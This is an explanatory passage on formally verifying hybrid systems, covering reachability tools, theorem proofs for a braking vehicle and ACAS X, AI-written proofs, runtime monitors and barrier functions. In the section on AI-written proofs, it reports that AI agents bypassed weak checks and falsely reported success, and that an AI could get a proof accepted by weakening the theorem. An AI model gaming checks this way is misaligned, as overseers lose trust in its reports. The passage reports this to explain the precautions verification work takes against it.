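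Suppose the vehicle has the same brakes and the obstacle is again 50 m ahead, but the vehicle's initial speed is uncertain, between 19 and 21 m/s. A simple formula for one-second steps treats the speed as constant during each step. Because the vehicle is braking, this overestimates the distance travelled by up to 2.5 m per step. The tool therefore adds the distance covered in one second at the highest speed to the upper limit of the position, and the distance covered at the lowest speed, minus 2.5 m, to the lower limit.

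In the first second, the vehicle travels between 19 − 2.5 = 16.5 m and 21 m, and its speed falls to between 14 and 16 m/s. In the next second, the position range becomes 16.5 + 14 − 2.5 = 28 m to 21 + 16 = 37 m. The calculated ranges compare with the exact ones as follows:

| Time | Speed | Calculated position | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19–21 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 14–16 m/s | 16.5–21 m | 16.5–18.5 m |
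| 2 s | 9–11 m/s | 28–37 m | 28–32 m |
| 3 s | 4–6 m/s | 34.5–48 m | 34.5–40.5 m |

In the fourth second, the upper limit rises to 54 m, so the tool cannot rule out a collision. This is a false alarm, because even at an initial speed of 21 m/s the vehicle stops after 44.1 m. The excess has grown from 2.5 m to 7.5 m in three steps, because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged result.

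Shorter steps reduce the excess, just as narrower speed bands did. With half-second steps, the upper limit never exceeds 49.5 m, which is enough for a proof, and with quarter-second steps it never exceeds 46.75 m. Each halving doubles the number of steps to compute. A formula that included the constant deceleration would give the exact ranges in the table.

The same calculation can check a deadline if the model includes a clock. The states in which the vehicle is still moving at 5 seconds or later form another unsafe set. The vehicle never enters this set because every speed in the range has reached zero by 4.2 seconds.

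### When the calculated set grows too fast

When the equations are nonlinear, as they are for a vehicle that steers, a tool can rarely avoid the excess altogether, and its steps become more elaborate. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on nonlinear dynamics (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool JuliaReach approximates the motion by a polynomial and then tests a proposed bound on the error. If the test fails, JuliaReach enlarges the bound or shortens the step.

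The growth depends heavily on the size of the starting set and on the tool. In one of their test problems, a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, each tool had to follow the system for 20 time units from three starting sets, the largest ten times as wide as the smallest. For one of the variables, the width of JuliaReach's final range rose from 0.003 to 0.031, roughly in proportion to the starting set. DynIbex's rose from 0.01 to 2.07, about two hundredfold, even though DynIbex had divided the largest starting set into smaller pieces. The equations were the same in each case, so most of DynIbex's final range was excess.

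A common remedy is to divide the starting set into subsets. On another problem, a pair of coupled oscillators, the tool CORA needed 13 subsets. Its developers also inserted two artificial boundaries by hand to shrink the calculated set along the way. Without these boundaries, according to Geretti and colleagues, the calculated set "would explode in size".

Since an alarm may be false, engineers have to investigate it. The solver dReal helps by returning a range of values for each variable within which there may be a violation. *Formal verification of octorotor flight envelope using barrier functions and SMT solving* (2021) notes that an engineer can pick values from these ranges and test them individually. If one produces a real violation, the design is unsafe, but if none does, engineers still don't know whether it is safe.

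### What the tools could handle in 2026

The two preceding examples come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their tools on shared problems. The organisers have the results reproduced independently and do not rank the tools. They published the 2026 results in July.

The number of state variables is an obvious source of cost. A method that divided the range of each variable into 100 cells would need 10,000 cells for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Current tools avoid such grids by storing each set as a geometric shape, and for *linear* systems, in which the rates of change are weighted sums of the variables and inputs, this works remarkably well. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, on linear dynamics, give these computation times:

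| Problem | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125 | 0.13 s | 0.04 s |
| The same, finer mesh | 1,000 | 3.04 s | 2.60 s |
| The same, finer still | 125,000 | 1,193 s | no result |
| Randomly generated system | 10 | 5.72 s | 0.18 s |
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | 26.70 s | no result |
| Spacecraft docking, aborted at 120 minutes | 4 | 10.94 s | 1.17 s |
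| The same, aborted at any time up to 240 minutes | 4 | 239 s | no result |

JuliaReach solved the heat problem with 125,000 variables in 3,180 seconds when it had to check the temperature only at fixed instants. Neither tool solved a version with a million variables. Althoff and colleagues consider the random systems the best guide to performance in practice, because developers cannot tune their tools to problems they have not seen. The main advance they report for 2026 is that the tools solved much harder random problems than before.

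The spacecraft results show that the number of variables is only part of the difficulty. The spacecraft model has just four, but uncertainty about when the spacecraft switches to its abort mode made CORA's calculation about 22 times slower, because the tool has to cover the motion that follows every possible switching time. For a braking vehicle, the equivalent is not knowing when the supervisor will order the stop.

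Two of the problems resemble that vehicle. One models an electric brake whose controller updates the motor command about a thousand times in a tenth of a second. The tools had to prove that the brake never reaches its target position in that time. JuliaReach took 0.10 seconds and CORA took 22.66. When the brake's physical parameters were uncertain, the times rose to 17 and 52 seconds, even though the organisers had shortened the period to be checked by a fifth.

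The other, from the nonlinear category, is a traffic scenario. A car with imperfect sensors follows a planned path under disturbances, and the tools have to prove that it does not hit anything or leave the road. Three of the six tools verified this, with JuliaReach taking 32, CORA 152 and DynIbex 573 seconds. However, JuliaReach treated each disturbance as unknown but constant, whereas the problem allows disturbances to vary over time, so its proof does not cover a gust that changes direction halfway through the manoeuvre. All three results apply to a single traffic scenario of limited duration.

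Most of these calculations stop at a time limit, but a problem with three vehicles driving in convoy shows one way to cover all later times. CORA had to prove that the vehicles always keep a minimum distance, even though they occasionally lose radio contact. It enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1% and checked that the motion re-enters the enlarged set. If every motion that starts in that set later returns to it, the states computed up to the return include all states the vehicles can reach afterwards. The calculation took 162 seconds.

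Tools that handle continuous motion still rarely check claims with no time limit, such as "after every fault, the vehicle eventually stops". One paper in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the proceedings of the workshop that hosts the competition, notes that the field has traditionally focused on safety and reachability. It proposes test problems with LTL requirements, including one car overtaking another, so that developers can compare their tools on such claims.

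## How does a machine-checked proof cover every run of a model?

Reachability tools start from particular numbers, such as an initial speed between 19 and 21 m/s, and most stop at a time limit. A vehicle with weaker brakes needs a new calculation. *Theorem proving* uses symbols instead, so a proof about a vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration b holds for all values of v and b that meet its assumptions. Such a proof can also cover unlimited time. Someone has to find the proof, and a program called a *theorem prover* then checks that every step follows from fixed rules.

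### Writing the vehicle as a program

The computer scientist André Platzer developed *differential dynamic logic* for proofs about hybrid systems. Its users write a system as a *hybrid program*, which resembles ordinary code but can contain differential equations. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) lists seven constructs:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Set x to the value of e, instantly |
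| `x := *` | Set x to any value at all |
| `?P` | Continue only if P is true, and otherwise discard the run |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | Let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time while Q stays true |
| `α; β` | Run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β |
| `α*` | Run α any number of times, including zero |

With x for position and a for acceleration, a vehicle under full braking is

`a := −b; {x' = v, v' = a & v ≥ 0}`

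The condition v ≥ 0 prevents the brakes from pushing the vehicle backwards.

The formula `[α]S` means that S is true after every run of α. A safety claim usually has the form

`Init → [α*]S`

If Init is true at the start, S is true after any number of repetitions of α. S is also true at every moment along the way, because a differential equation may run for any length of time. A run can end halfway through the braking, so S has to be true there too.

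### The braking proof

Nobody can check unlimited repetitions one at a time. The proof relies instead on an *inductive invariant*, a condition J that meets three requirements:

1. `Init → J`: J is true at the start.
2. `J → [α]J`: if J is true before one repetition, it is true afterwards.
3. `J → S`: wherever J is true, the system is safe.

The first two requirements make J true after one repetition, therefore after two, and so on without limit. The third turns that into safety.

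For the vehicle, S is x ≤ m, where m is the obstacle's position. (This version counts coming to rest against the obstacle as safe.) S cannot serve as its own invariant, because a vehicle can be short of the obstacle and already too fast to stop. J has to include the speed. The stopping condition from the first section does so, and in a form without fractions it is

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

Let Init be J together with b > 0 and v ≥ 0. The first requirement then holds trivially. The third holds because v² is never negative, so 2b(m − x) is not negative, and therefore x ≤ m.

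The second requirement follows from the earlier hand calculation. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so if the stopping distance starts no larger than the gap, it stays no larger.

This argument doesn't require calculating where the vehicle is at a given time, so it also works for equations that nobody can solve. A condition that the motion preserves is a *differential invariant*. According to *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026), if a condition in real arithmetic is a differential invariant of polynomial equations, an algorithm can find a proof that it is. Finding J is harder, and because reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable, no algorithm can find a suitable J for every safe system.

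### Proving the deadline and the standstill

So far the proof covers only one part of safety closure, that no harm occurs on the way. The program above is unsuitable for proving the rest. Once v reaches zero, the braking equation cannot continue without making v negative, so time in the model stops. The claim "After 5 seconds the vehicle is at rest" would be true only because no run lasts 5 seconds.

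The remedy is to give a stationary vehicle the option of standing still, and to add a clock c that starts at zero:

`(a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0)); {x' = v, v' = a, c' = 1 & v ≥ 0}`

Let V be the initial speed, and let J also require that either v = 0 or v + bc = V. While the vehicle brakes, v falls at the rate b and bc rises at the rate b, so their sum remains V. Once v is zero, it stays zero. When c reaches V/b, bc equals V, so v is zero and the vehicle is at rest from then on. For V = 20 m/s and b = 5 m/s², this happens at 4 seconds.

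Together, the two conditions prove all three parts of safety closure for this model. But the standstill follows directly from the assumption, written `a := 0`, that the vehicle holds its position.

### When may the controller accelerate?

Fulton and Platzer's controller can also accelerate if there will still be room to brake afterwards. To find out how much room that takes, let A be the acceleration, ε the longest time between choices and C the condition for accelerating. Without disturbances, the program is:

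`((?C; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}`

C has to guarantee that J is still true at the next choice. In ε seconds of acceleration, the vehicle travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. From that speed it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. The gap must cover both distances:

εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b) ≤ m − x.

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

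v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ m − x.

The left-hand side grows with ε, so a gap that suffices for the full cycle suffices at every earlier moment. If C is false, the controller brakes, which preserves J as before. Braking has no test, so the controller always has an option. If every option had a test and all of them failed, the model could not continue, and the safety formula could be true for that reason alone.

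With A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s², ε = 0.1 s and v = 20 m/s, the vehicle needs a gap of 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 m, to accelerate safely for one more cycle. The 40 m is its braking distance from 20 m/s. It travels another 2 m while accelerating, and braking from 20.2 m/s instead of 20 m/s adds 0.8 m. At a gap of 42.5 m, it can still stop if it brakes now, but if it accelerates for one more cycle, it will hit the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s even under full braking. If the cycle lasted 0.5 s, the required gap would be about 54 m, so a vehicle 50 m from the obstacle could not safely accelerate.

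The program does not specify when the controller accelerates, so the proof covers every controller that brakes whenever C is false, however complicated its other reasons for braking. Engineers call this family of controllers a *control envelope*, and a runtime monitor can check that the installed controller stays within it.

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that automatically derives the same conditions for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track, except that the derived conditions require strictly more room than the minimum. The user gives the program a model with blanks for the starting condition and for the tests on each action. To simplify the problem, the program first assumes that the train brakes forever. If braking can't stop the train in time, no other strategy can, so this gives the largest possible set of safe starting states.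 The program then calculates when the train can accelerate for one cycle and still be in that set. For systems that must switch between actions to stay safe, it considers a limited number of switches.

### Safe regions for aircraft advice

Unlike the braking controller, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is too complex to model completely. It tells pilots to change their rate of climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close, in order to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) studied ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it.

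ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that an optimisation program calculated in advance, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The system interpolates between the stored points. The table defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space, which made a direct proof about the table intractable. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved which situations each possible advisory is safe in, then compared those situations with the table's advice.

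For example, an advisory may tell a pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. A pilot who complies accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft climbs at that rate. Doing only the minimum produces the lowest compliant path, and every other compliant path lies above it. If the other aircraft always stays below or to the side of the danger zone around the lowest path, it also stays outside the danger zone around every other compliant path.

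Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and approach each other at 800 ft/s. A minimal climb gains 100 ft in about 5.6 seconds, during which the aircraft come about 4,440 ft closer. With the 500 ft safety distance added, the advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,940 ft apart and the pilot responds at once. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the required separation grows by 4,000 ft. The model by Jeannin and colleagues also covers a worse case, in which the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

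These safe regions serve as the invariant. In the model, the system may issue an advisory only if the aircraft are in that advisory's safe region, and the pilot may then fly in any way that complies with it. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, to prove that no near collision occurs after any number of advisories.

The proof depends on several assumptions about the encounter:

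- Both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and the horizontal speed between them is constant.
- The other aircraft's vertical speed is constant.
- The pilot complies within a set delay, typically 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 seconds for a stronger one.
- The aircraft's vertical acceleration has a known limit.

They acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee. A second aircraft that turns or levels off is outside the proof.

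### Comparing the regions with the table

The ACAS X tables store scores for over 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. Jeannin and colleagues compared the tables' advisories with their regions under 16 settings for the pilot's delay and acceleration. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a conflict wherever the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another available advisory would have met it.

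They checked whether each advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it forever, across the 196 billion combinations with no previous advisory in force. Each setting produced between 14.8 and 15.5 billion conflicts, or nearly 8%. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice to avoid distracting the pilot and strengthens it later if necessary. Its developers considered such cases false alarms.

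In response, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. They also proved regions in which advisories meet this weaker condition, and the number of conflicts fell to between 32 and 899 million. Not all of these conflicts are dangerous, because the proven conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory was safeable under the proven condition.

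Some conflicts revealed bad advice. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards another that is 4,000 ft away, 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min. Without advice, the climbing aircraft would pass about 560 ft above the other. The table's advice is not to climb. If the pilot levels off and receives no further advisory, the two aircraft nearly collide about 20 seconds later. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

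In another case, later advice could not have corrected the mistake. Two aircraft are descending, the lower one at 2,000 ft/min and the higher one, 300 ft above it, at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advice to the lower aircraft is to maintain its descent. The strongest descent that ACAS X can advise is 2,500 ft/min, so the lower aircraft cannot descend as fast as the higher one. An immediate instruction to climb would have avoided the near collision.

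### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) model the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, which drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies predictably. A confused manoeuvre by the other pilot can interfere just as much as a hostile one. To prove safety, they have to find a strategy for the advised pilot that works against everything the other may do.

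In one model, the other aircraft can change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a known limit c. ACAS X does not track that acceleration, so the advised pilot cannot react to each change. The pilot's winning strategy is to add c to the advisory's minimum acceleration. If both are a quarter of gravity, the pilot accelerates at half of gravity. The vertical speed between the two aircraft then changes at least as fast as it would if the other aircraft kept a constant vertical speed, so the original safe regions still apply.

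In a separate model, the other aircraft can vary the horizontal closing speed up to a maximum, but cannot turn back. The safe region is smaller because the advisory must be safe at every closing speed in the range. Cleaveland and colleagues combine vertical manoeuvres with the safeable condition, but leave the combination with horizontal manoeuvres to future work.

The game proof is weaker in one respect, because it shows only that some response avoids a near collision, while Jeannin and colleagues proved that every compliant response does. A pilot who accelerates at the minimum complies with the advisory but may not escape an aircraft accelerating in the same direction. The vertical model also has the pilot respond immediately. No strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft, so the proof requires the advised aircraft to be able to accelerate by at least the advisory's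 minimum plus c.

### What proof adds to testing, and what it costs

The 648 billion checks cover only the stored points. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it gives no guarantee for the advice that ACAS X interpolates between those points. The checks also assume that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly. The study therefore does not prove that ACAS X itself is safe.

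The theorem about the safe regions covers every combination of position and speed in a region, for encounters of any length. The proof leaves quantities such as the pilot's minimum acceleration as symbols rather than fixed numbers. Developers can therefore compare a new version of the table with the same regions without repeating the proof.

Finding such a proof takes expert work. Jeannin and colleagues wrote their proof scripts by hand and spent most of their effort simplifying arithmetic. A procedure called *quantifier elimination* can in principle decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomials, but its running time grows so fast with the number of variables that it could not handle their 18-variable formulas without help. They also described the safe regions in two ways, using a formula about "all future times" that was convenient for the proof and plain inequalities that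 were quick to compare with the table. They first tried to prove safety directly from the inequalities, which was much harder, and eventually proved the two descriptions equivalent.

The effort needed for a proof rises steeply with the complexity of the claim. Cleaveland and colleagues wrote a 163-step script for their simplest model, and KeYmaera X checked it in 18 seconds. Their safeable model with a steadily flying second aircraft needed 3,402 steps and took half an hour to check. The number of steps is only a rough measure of effort, because an author can write more steps to make checking faster.

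### Proofs written by AI

By 2026, AI systems could do much of this work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's 2025 language model GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails. GPT-5 then summarises the lessons from that attempt and tries again.

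They tested this on five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically: a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a nuclear plant's coolant system, an oscillator, and a forest with predators and prey. GPT-5 proved all five, within a budget of $24 each. When it received a full list of its earlier attempts instead of the summaries, it proved only two. The coolant problem combines a deadline for absorbing heat with a limit on the coolant used. The researchers report anecdotally that a human expert took three days to prove it. GPT-5's first successful set of runs took 47 minutes and cost $6.90.

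The forest problem shows the kind of idea such a proof needs. A forest department must keep two animal populations above a minimum forever, but it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. In GPT-5's proof, the department tops both populations up to their equilibrium, where neither changes, so the length of the wait no longer matters. This works only if neither population starts above the equilibrium, because the department cannot remove animals, so the invariant includes that condition. In a related problem in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, reachability tools had to follow similar equations for only 3.64 time units.

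AI can also propose the invariant itself. *BarrierBench* (2025) used language models to suggest *barrier certificates*, functions that separate the safe states from the unsafe ones and take the place of J for continuous motion. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller, and SMT solvers or the theorem prover Lean then check them. The method verified 81 of 105 systems, and SMT solvers alone could not have completed the proofs for 22 of those 81.

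One of their examples has two state variables, so each state is a point on a plane. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the circle of radius 1 around the origin as a barrier. Three of the four checks correspond to the requirements on J: the starting states lie inside the circle, the unsafe states lie outside it, and the motion points inwards at every point on the circle. The fourth is that the controller stays within its limits. SMT solvers verified everything except the direction of motion, which they could not verify because of a cosine in the equations. The AI proved that condition in Lean on its third attempt.

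A theorem prover rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, but an AI could still get a proof accepted by making the theorem easier. Cao and colleagues therefore fix the theorem in advance, let the AI write only the proof, and reject proofs with unproven placeholders or extra axioms. Experience with ordinary software suggests such precautions are necessary. Philipp (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that AI agents wrote security software and proved 49,280 separate conditions about it, with 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable work by hand. When the checks were weak, however, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success. Some defects surfaced only in tests or when people reviewed the specifications.

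A prover cannot check whether the model is the intended one. Doll and Shames (2026) warn in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* that Lean guarantees theorems but not definitions, and that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable. If someone types −2b instead of −b in the braking equation, a prover will accept a proof that a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 20 m, when it actually needs 40 m.

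## What can be checked and corrected while the system is running?

The proof about the braking vehicle applies to any controller that brakes when it must, on any road where the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration. Nobody can be certain in advance whether a particular vehicle will meet both conditions on a particular day, but an onboard program can check them during the drive. It compares each proposed command with the control rules in the proof and each new measurement with the proof's model, and it intervenes if either check fails.

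### Why a physical monitor has to act early

A monitor for ordinary software can often wait until a program is about to break a rule and then halt it. This does not work for a moving car, which keeps moving after its software halts. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, call it "fundamentally flawed" to monitor only the critical property in a physical system, because nobody can turn back time and try something else.

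For example, if a car must stay at least 1 ft from other cars, a monitor that measures only distance may not report a violation until a collision is inevitable. A useful monitor therefore checks whether the car is still in the invariant set.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers have used one arrangement for this since the 1990s, the *Simplex architecture*. It is a form of *runtime assurance*, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use as the general name for systems that alter unsafe commands during operation. For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, each cycle has four steps:

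1. The unverified controller proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 m/s². This controller can be a neural network, a human driver or a program that nobody has analysed.
2. The monitor calculates which state the vehicle would be in at the next decision if it carried out the command.
3. The switching rule checks whether that state is in a set that is invariant under the fallback controller. If it is, the command goes through unchanged.
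4. If it is not, the fallback controller, which engineers have verified, takes over. Here it brakes as hard as possible.

At 20 m/s with decisions every 0.1 seconds, the switching point is a gap of about 42.8 m, as calculated earlier. The monitor therefore lets the command through at 43 m and replaces it with braking at 42.5 m.

The central claim to prove is that the fallback is safe when it starts from any state in which the switch can occur. This requires proving that the fallback keeps the vehicle inside the invariant set, which must contain no harmful states, and that a command that passes the check cannot take the vehicle out of the set before the next decision. If the unverified controller can steer, a proof about straight-line braking is not enough, because the switch may occur in the middle of a bend, where full braking could make the vehicle spin. The switching rule must also allow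 for the distance the vehicle covers while the brakes build up pressure.

Neither proof mentions how the unverified controller works. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can therefore change that controller without repeating the verification.

Calculating a large invariant set in advance may be impractical for a complicated plant. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state during each cycle. It accepts the command only if the simulated manoeuvre avoids harm throughout and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be invariant, such as the states in which the vehicle is at rest. This allows even an unverified program to plan the fallback manoeuvres. If the program fails to find a new one, the vehicle carries out the last one that passed the check. However, a long simulation is more sensitive to noise and model errors.

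Designers also have to decide when the fallback returns control to the unverified controller. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a *latched* system waits for a separate release condition, such as approval by a person. This choice matters for the third part of safety closure, staying in the safe set, because after an emergency stop an unlatched system would let the unverified controller drive off again whenever there was room to brake.

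### Turning a proof into a test on measurements

The monitor itself can be wrong, for example, if an engineer writes the switching rule by hand and forgets the reaction time or one of the model's assumptions. Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* method avoids such omissions by deriving the monitor's tests from the proven model.

It starts from two successive sets of measurements, x and x⁺, and the question of whether the model could have got from the first to the second. If a quantity grows at the rate x² + x, for instance, it can go from 2 to 3 but not from 2 to 1. In differential dynamic logic, the question is the formula

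`⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)`

The angle brackets require the condition to be true after at least one run of the model α, whereas the square brackets in `[α]S` require it to be true after every run.

Searching for such a run several times a second would be too slow, so KeYmaera X does the logical work once, before deployment. It transforms the formula step by step until only inequalities about the old and new values are left, and proves that any pair of values satisfying them also satisfies the original formula. During operation, the monitor only has to check the measured values against these inequalities.

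Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, show the result for a slow robot that drives towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot's top speed is V, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. In the model, the robot may choose any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. The test for a proposed speed v⁺ is essentially

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

At a top speed of 25 cm/s with 0.22 seconds between decisions, εV is 5.5 cm. If the obstacle is closer than that, only a speed of zero passes the check.

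A second test checks the physics. If the robot is travelling at speed v, and the sensor reports a distance d⁺ at time t⁺ after the last decision, the test is

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the distance the robot can still cover before its next decision. The test requires only what the safety proof needs. It doesn't require the robot to be exactly where the model predicts, because real sensor readings would constantly fail such a test. Suppose the robot is 30 cm from a box, driving towards it at 25 cm/s, and someone pushes the box 10 cm closer. After 0.2 seconds the sensor reads 15 cm, although the model predicts 25 cm because it assumes that obstacles stand still. The test requires only 0.5 cm, so the reading passes. A pass therefore means the invariant still holds, even if the model was wrong about what happened.

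(Mitsch and Platzer also derive wider tests for sensors and actuators with limited errors.)

### What the monitor can recover from

The monitor can detect a bad command and a departure from the physical model at different times. Mitsch and Platzer prove a recoverability theorem for each case.

The monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the actuators and use the fallback's command instead. By definition, every fallback command passes the control test, so the proven controller could have chosen it. If the vehicle was in the invariant set before the command, and its next motion follows the model, it will still be in the set afterwards.

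The monitor detects a departure from the physical model only by its effects. Suppose the measurements match the model up to one moment and fail the test at the next. The theorem guarantees that the invariant would hold if the fallback acted from the earlier moment and the motion then followed the model. But the monitor raises the alarm at the later moment, after the unexpected motion has happened.

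The difference can determine whether the vehicle stops in time. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40.5 m, half a metre more than it needs to stop. It brakes fully, but a wet patch halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s². A tenth of a second later, its speed is 19.75 m/s instead of the predicted 19.5, and a sufficiently precise monitor raises an alarm. By then the gap is 38.5 m, and the vehicle needs 39 m to stop even if the rest of the road is dry. It will hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s. With the original gap of 50 m, it could lose half its braking power for about a second and still stop if full grip then returned.

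Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that when the physics test fails, their program reports the violation and leaves its control loop, and any action after that is an unverified best effort.

### From inequalities to machine code

Even a correct formula can go wrong on a real processor, because computers round numbers and compilers contain bugs. VeriPhy is a chain of tools that carries the proof from the model down to the program that the processor runs:

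- KeYmaera X proves the model safe, derives the two tests and proves that a program combining them with the fallback is safe.
- A proof in a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, justifies replacing real numbers with intervals between 32-bit integers. Each interval is certain to contain the true result of a calculation. If an interval is too wide to show whether a proposed command passes, the program brakes.
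- A third prover, HOL4, covers the translation into the programming language CakeML, whose compiler comes with its own proof of correctness. The compiler then produces the machine code.

The chain still relies on unproven parts, including the cores of the theorem provers, an arithmetic solver and the drivers that read the sensors and command the motors. The unverified controller must also be unable to overwrite the monitor's memory. The physics test includes timing, so a late decision counts as a violation.

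Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a small robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at speeds from 10 to 25 cm/s, making a decision about every 0.2 seconds. One of its controllers was deliberately faulty and switched to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The robot also stopped before reaching an obstacle that moved towards it, and followed one that moved away.

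The remaining gap was no larger than the sensor's possible error of 3 cm. The proof of the machine code treats that error as zero, so the researchers covered it with a safety margin. They also simulated malicious obstacles and large disturbances, and the monitor detected both as violations of the model. Their account of what followed is inconsistent, since the text says that braking kept the simulated robot safe but a caption mentions collisions caused by the environment.

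### How often does the physics test fail?

The robot moved so slowly that its model did not need to include acceleration. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied the same tools to a simulated car that accelerates and steers. They proved that the car stays within a set distance of its planned path and meets a speed limit at each waypoint. Avoiding collisions then depends on a planner choosing a safe path. Because a monitor that never let the car move would be safe but useless, they also proved that a moving car that has not passed its next waypoint can still reach it.

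The car drove on three tracks in AirSim, a simulator with more detailed physics than the model. The table gives the results for the controller that complied best overall, and for amateur human drivers:

| Track | Average speed | Rejected commands | Failed physics tests | Failed physics tests, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
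| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

No safety violation occurred on any track, but two thirds of the physics tests failed on the fast track, so the theorem accounts for little of the safe outcome there. The researchers chose a 1 m tolerance to stress the controllers. A wider tolerance would have produced fewer failures but weakened the claim, since a car allowed to stray further from its path needs more empty road on either side.

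### Correcting a command gradually

Simplex monitors either pass a command or replace it entirely. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers when the only replacement is full braking. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. For the braking vehicle, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would be left after a full stop. The vehicle is in the invariant set as long as h is not negative.

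At acceleration a, the gap d shrinks at the rate v, and the braking distance grows at the rate va/b. So h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). A filter permits an acceleration only if

−v(1 + a/b) ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all. For a moving vehicle, the condition is equivalent to

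a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

If the proposed acceleration is too high, the filter replaces it with the closest value that meets the condition. At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the vehicle may still accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 80 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it must not speed up, at 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully. Full braking always meets the condition because it keeps h constant, so the filter always has at least one allowed value.

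The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function. It changes at the rate −v whatever the acceleration, so at any given moment no choice of acceleration could affect whether the condition holds.

A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With α = 4, the vehicle may accelerate at 5 m/s² even with a gap of 50 m. This is safe only if the filter updates often enough. If it updates every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle still has about 6 m to spare at the next update. If the vehicle holds that acceleration for half a second, it reaches 22.5 m/s and needs 50.6 m to stop, but the gap is only 39.4 m. The condition guarantees safety in continuous time, so a real filter needs an extra margin for the time between updates.

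The filter also does not guarantee that the vehicle will stop. If a driver keeps the accelerator pressed, the filter lets h shrink towards zero without reaching it. The vehicle keeps approaching the obstacle more and more slowly, without hitting it or coming to rest, so a stopping deadline needs a separate rule.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

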